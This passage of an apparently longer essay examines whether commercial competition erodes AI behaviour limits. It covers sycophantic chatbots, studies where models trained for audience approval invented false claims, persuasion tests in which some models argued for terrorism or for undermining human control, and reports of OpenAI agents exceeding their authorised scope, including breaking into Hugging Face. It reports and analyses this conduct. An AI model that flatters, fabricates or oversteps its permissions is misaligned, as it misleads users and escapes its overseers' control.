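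Four months later, users had the opposite complaint. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but a backlash against the new model's colder personality forced it to bring GPT-4o back (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it said some paying subscribers had wanted the model back because they needed more time to move creative work to the new one and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". Their feedback shaped the next two versions. GPT-5.1 had a more conversational tone and let users choose presets such as Friendly, Candid and Quirky (Axios, 2025, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer*).

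OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. Some of them objected to GPT-5.2's guardrails, which OpenAI had added partly to discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. OpenAI had by then spent months making its newer models warmer, so the 0.1% figure doesn't show that few people wanted warmth.

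While OpenAI gave users more control over tone, it tightened other constraints. In October 2025 it updated its default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that this cut unsatisfactory answers by 65–80%. That month it also added a section to the Model Spec to discourage emotional reliance on the model. The section is root-level, so users can't override it.

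ChatGPT was reassuring people who had only asked for information, telling them to "take a breath" or that they weren't broken. Some users found this condescending and cancelled their subscriptions, according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*. OpenAI toned down this language in GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026. The company's release notes give no figures on how the change affected people who were in distress.

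OpenAI addressed flattery again in October 2026, when it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model from August. Its answers to health questions were 12% shorter, and its score on them fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, even after an adjustment for length. OpenAI changed length and flattery together, so nobody outside the company can tell which change made the results worse. But the decline suggests that removing flattery won't necessarily make a model more accurate, even though training for warmth often made models less accurate.

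The update didn't affect the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* adds that OpenAI also rewrote the Model Spec in October, dropping most of its detailed rules on style. ChatGPT's tone should now adapt to each user's preferences. But complaints continued. In November OpenAI began to merge ChatGPT's conversational mode with its more businesslike work mode. One early user quoted in TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* called the result "awful".

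Users have strongly influenced ChatGPT's tone, but they haven't brought back the flattery of April 2025. OpenAI claims that GPT-5 gives sycophantic answers less than a third as often as earlier models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* cites two outside tests with similar results. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found safety improvements in GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol did less to encourage delusions and dependence. A company can apparently satisfy much of the demand for warmth while reducing sycophancy, at least on the measures it chooses to track.

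### Do people prefer a model that agrees with them?

Complaints come from the users who care most, so experiments with randomly assigned models are a better guide to what ordinary users want. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how often 11 widely used models endorsed what users said they had done. The models did so about 50% more often than people did. When Reddit readers had voted that a post's author was in the wrong, the models said the author was not in the wrong 51% of the time.

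They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a conflict, imagined themselves in it, and saw an answer that either supported them or said they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not. In both, people rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher for quality and were about 13% more willing to use the model again. They also became more certain that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship, by 25% and 10% respectively in the live conversations. A later version in *Science*, with about 2,400 participants, reports similar results.

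These figures suggest only a moderate commercial reason to flatter. Quality ratings differed by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and people who said they would return may not do so. In the first experiment, the alternative to flattery was an answer that took the other side, so people may have disliked being told they were wrong more than they liked being told they were right.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, addressed this by adding a neutral model, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The other two were a sycophantic model and one that challenged the user's views. All three had the same instructions on tone, so the comparison separates agreement from warmth. The 500 participants had a short conversation with each model, in random order and without labels,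 and then chose the one they most wanted to continue with. They chose the sycophantic model 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had no preference.

People who chose the flattering model tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging model were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. In a separate comparison, participants didn't rate the flattering model's information and practical advice significantly higher than the neutral model's. A developer who refuses to flatter would therefore disappoint many users, but 45% of participants preferred one of the alternatives.

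The preference doesn't seem to wear off quickly. In another study, the same researchers divided 1,364 people between the three models and a group that used no AI. Those with a model discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic model felt increasingly understood by it, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral model (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). Because the researchers assigned the models and scheduled the conversations, the study can't show how many people would have chosen to keep coming back.

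More flattery doesn't always make a model more popular, however. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary model with an objective version and two sycophantic versions, one stronger than the other, in everyday tasks. The ordinary model had the highest average scores for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), while the objective one scored 3.76 and 3.73. People also felt less respected by the objective model than by any of the others. Users similarly objected to GPT-5's coldness. This suggests that a developer has more to lose by removing warmth than to gain by adding flattery. But the ordinary model may already have been fairly sycophantic, if it resembled the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested.

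### Training a model to win customers

GPT-4o, a general chatbot, flattered users because its training rewarded approval. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when a business trains a model for its own commercial success. "Moloch" is a popular name for situations where competition pushes everyone towards a result that nobody wants.

They used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1 8B, and three tasks. In the sales task, the model wrote a pitch for a product based on its Amazon description. In the election task, it wrote a campaign statement based on a candidate's biography. In the social media task, it wrote a post about a news article. They instructed the models to stay truthful. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

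Training worked as follows.

1. The model wrote two messages about the same item, with some private reasoning before each.
2. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different life stories. Each gave its thoughts on the messages and chose one.
3. In the simpler method, called rejection fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience had chosen, along with the reasoning behind it.
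4. In the second method, called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts about both messages.

The researchers then had audiences choose between the trained model's messages and the original model's. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content, such as false claims about a product.

According to the abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so a "6.3% increase in sales" means simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time, whereas the harms are relative increases, most of them from low starting rates.

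The first two comparisons also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3-point sales gain came from Llama with the simpler method, which raised deception by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deception came from Llama with text feedback. In the election comparison, the gain in votes came from Llama and the harms from Qwen. This table puts each gain beside the harm from the same run.

| Task | Model and method | Gain (points) | Harm | Rate before | Rate after | Relative rise |
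|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, simpler method | 6.3 | False product claims | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | False product claims | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | 26.2% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | Populism | 23.02% | 24.97% | 8.5% |
| Elections | Qwen, simpler method | 2.4 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 22.3% |
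| Elections | Qwen, simpler method | 2.4 | Populism | 26.69% | 30.01% | 12.5% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 188.6% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | Harmful encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% | 16.3% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from 23 misleading pitches to about 27, out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and its count for the original Llama ranged from 18 to 26, so a difference of four is weak evidence. The rise in social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much stronger evidence.

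A little algebra helps to explain the results. If a share p of messages contains a false claim, and such a message beats an honest one with probability w, then false claims make up this share of the winning messages:

p² + 2p(1 − p) · w

If p is 2.28% and false claims win 57% of their comparisons, 2.6% of the winners contain false claims. A slight advantage with the audience would therefore be enough to produce the rise in Llama's deceptive sales pitches.

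The same formula can't easily account for Qwen's social media posts. Even if posts with false information had won every comparison, their share among the winners would only have doubled, from 1.7% to 3.3%. Yet the trained model's rate was 4.0% with the simpler method and 4.8% with text feedback. Qwen probably learned something more general from the winning posts, such as to include striking details, and then made some up, which would be a case of spillover. In one example, the original model gave no figures for a bombing that had killed at least 78 people, while the version trained with text feedback put the number of deaths at 80.

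### What the simulated audiences can't show

Harm rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, method and type of harm, but success and deception don't always increase together. In the other two combinations, both for Llama on social media, disinformation fell while engagement rose. With the simpler method, Qwen's false product claims rose by 57% although its pitches became hardly any more successful.

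The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by traits such as age, income and education, the trained models were more successful in most comparisons, but harm rose in only 13 of the 20 combinations. Populism and false product claims still increased on average, while disinformation in elections didn't change and harmful encouragement fell slightly.

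The researchers checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated figure. This shows that the training made the pitches more appealing to people, but not that the false claims were the reason, since only about one pitch in 40 contained any.

The simulated customers in this test only said which description would make them more likely to buy. A real customer who buys a watch case because the pitch says it is silicone (a detail the trained model invented in one pitch) can return it, leave a bad review and avoid the seller in future. The simulated customers couldn't do any of this, and they couldn't check a claim. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise made-up information. The experiment also had no rival company, because the model trained by competing against itself.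 The results therefore show what a business might get if it trained a model only on people's first reactions, but not whether that business would do well or whether its competitors would copy it.

### When does it pay to drop a constraint?

Whether a developer benefits from dropping a constraint depends on how many customers it gains and what it loses in other ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers A and B share a market of 10 million customers, each worth $100 a year, and both have a rule against flattery. If one drops the rule, it gains a million customers from the other but loses $60 million through lawsuits and lost trust. The table shows yearly earnings in millions of dollars, with A's first.

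| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | 500, 500 | 400, 540 |
| A drops the rule | 540, 400 | 440, 440 |

Whatever B does, A earns $40 million more by dropping the rule, and the same is true for B. If both drop it, neither wins customers from the other and both still pay the costs, so each earns $440 million instead of $500 million. El and Zou call this pattern a race to the bottom.

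The result depends on one comparison. If m is the value of a customer, d the number of customers who switch and L the cost in lawsuits and trust, dropping the rule pays when

m · d > L

In the example, $100 million is more than $60 million. If L were $150 million, both developers would keep the rule without anyone forcing them to.

A law that binds both developers adds an expected fine to the cost of dropping the rule. If q is the chance of getting caught and F is the fine, dropping the rule pays only when m · d > L + q · F. A $100 million fine with a 50% chance of detection raises the right-hand side to $110 million, so both developers keep the rule and pay no fine. They each earn $500 million, which is $60 million more than without the law.

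If the law applies only to A, it makes A worse off. B drops the rule and earns $540 million, while A earns $400 million. Even a law that binds both developers equally can leave both worse off if customers can switch to a model the law doesn't cover. If each developer lost a million customers to a free model of this kind, each would earn $400 million, less than the $440 million each would have earned if both had dropped the rule. Both would then have a financial reason to oppose the law.

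Customers also want different things. If dropping the rule attracted 1.5 million individuals worth $100 each but drove away 300,000 business customers worth $500 each, the gain and loss would cancel out, and any cost from lawsuits would make the change unprofitable. Offering presets, as OpenAI does, lets a developer attract the individuals with less risk of losing the businesses.

A change may also attract customers long before it harms the company. OpenAI's user tests in April 2025 showed the immediate appeal of a flattering model, but the embarrassment of withdrawing it came days later, and the lawsuits later still. A company that judges a change by a few weeks of data will tend to underestimate L.

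### Have competing developers relaxed together?

If competition wore down every constraint, rival developers' models should all become laxer over time. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this. The research organisation FAR.AI had instructed models in August 2025 to persuade users of various claims, some in favour of terrorism or child abuse. Models that refused to help with such crimes directly often agreed to argue for them. Even the most cautious model attempted persuasion in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases.

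Six months later, the researchers tested newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade users on the clearly harmful topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried on almost all of them, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate depended partly on the prompt, which told the model to persuade "as if your life depends on it". When the researchers removed that sentence and another describing the task as research, the model still tried 75% of the time.

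Competition alone doesn't explain why three companies in the same market moved in different directions. Google's record also looks more like neglect than strategy. The share of harmful cases that Gemini Pro attempted rose and fell from release to release over the previous year, with no overall trend. Gemini 3 Flash, the smaller model in the same generation, did better than Gemini 3 Pro, which attempted about 90% of the harmful cases when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length. Kowal and colleagues conclude that keeping such rates low takes sustained effort in training and testing.

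This is a weak test of commercial pressure, though. Hardly any customers want a chatbot that argues for terrorism, and the publicity would be terrible, so d is tiny and L is large in the formula above, and competition should do little to weaken this constraint. The constraints most at risk are those that many customers dislike and few outsiders would object to losing, such as limits on flattery. Even the stricter companies' models were less strict about claims that people disagree on. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for conspiracy theories, or for undermining human control of AI, only 15–20% of the time. That was still an improvement on earlier models, which had hardly ever refused.

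Developers also seem to have given their models different characters. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on over 300,000 generated requests that set two values against each other, such as fairness and profit. The models diverged sharply in more than 70,000 cases, with some favouring a value that others opposed.

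On the most divisive requests, Claude models refused up to seven times as often as other models, and their responses put more emphasis on ethical responsibility. Responses from OpenAI's models tended to emphasise efficiency, while those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok put more emphasis on emotional depth and connection. Grok 4 also answered more of the requests that other models treated as harmful. All 12 models refused more often when a request involved a risk of child grooming.

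These differences are more consistent with companies appealing to different customers than with every company copying the least restricted model. But the researchers tested the models at a single point in time, so the results can't show whether the companies are becoming more alike. The comparison may also favour Anthropic's view of good behaviour, because the list of values came from conversations with Claude and Claude models did most of the scoring.

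Openly released models limit what any one company's restraint can achieve. El and Zou first tried to train OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the election task, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the data because it blocks election content. They then did the same training on Llama and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's rule protected its own model and kept the company out of election persuasion, but it didn't stop the training. Anyone can also retrain an open model to break rules that its developer taught it, as the section on later training described.

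### What keeps constraints in place?

Lawsuits are one reason for a developer to keep an unpopular constraint. OpenAI faces at least 13 over ChatGPT, according to Tom's Hardware, after the *Wall Street Journal* linked long conversations with GPT-4o to seven suicides and other deaths. The reports don't establish that the model caused the deaths. In October 2026 Arizona's attorney general also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hidden features that made ChatGPT especially flattering in order to keep people, including children, using it longer. If courts accept such claims, flattery could cost companies money even when it increases engagement.

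Consumer law already covers some of the behaviour in *Moloch's Bargain*. As El and Zou note, United States law prohibits deceptive sales practices, so a seller whose model makes up what a product is made of could be breaking the law. Someone still has to notice the false claim and act on it, which is hard when a model writes thousands of pitches and only a few in every hundred are misleading.

Developers sometimes hold back a product without a law requiring it. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a costly decision for a company with strong competitors, which suggests that commercial pressure doesn't always override such constraints. But OpenAI also had practical reasons to hold the model back.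 Its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, so another incident would have seriously damaged its reputation, and business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Commercial interest and safety largely align on this constraint but often conflict over flattery.

The decision also applied only to one model. By December AISI had already tested a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra.

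China's regulations on AI services that imitate human interaction, which took effect on 15 July 2026, set a common rule for competing developers. A draft from December 2025 would have required providers to warn users against excessive use and to step in when users showed signs of addiction. Shortly before the rules took effect, the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were going to disable their human-like custom agents. As in the two-developer example with a law that binds both sides, neither company has to fear that the other will keep the feature and take its customers. Such a rule can also be blunt, since the companies responded by removing a feature rather than making it safer.

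Some US states have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025, and a similar California law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. SB 243 requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. Operators must also have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for the greater of $1,000 or their actual losses. At the invented $100 per customer, one successful claim for the minimum would cancel out a year's income from ten customers.

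Both laws set minimum requirements for disclosure and suicide prevention, but neither bans flattery. A companion app can remind users that it is a machine, refer them to a crisis line when they need one, and still agree with everything else they say.
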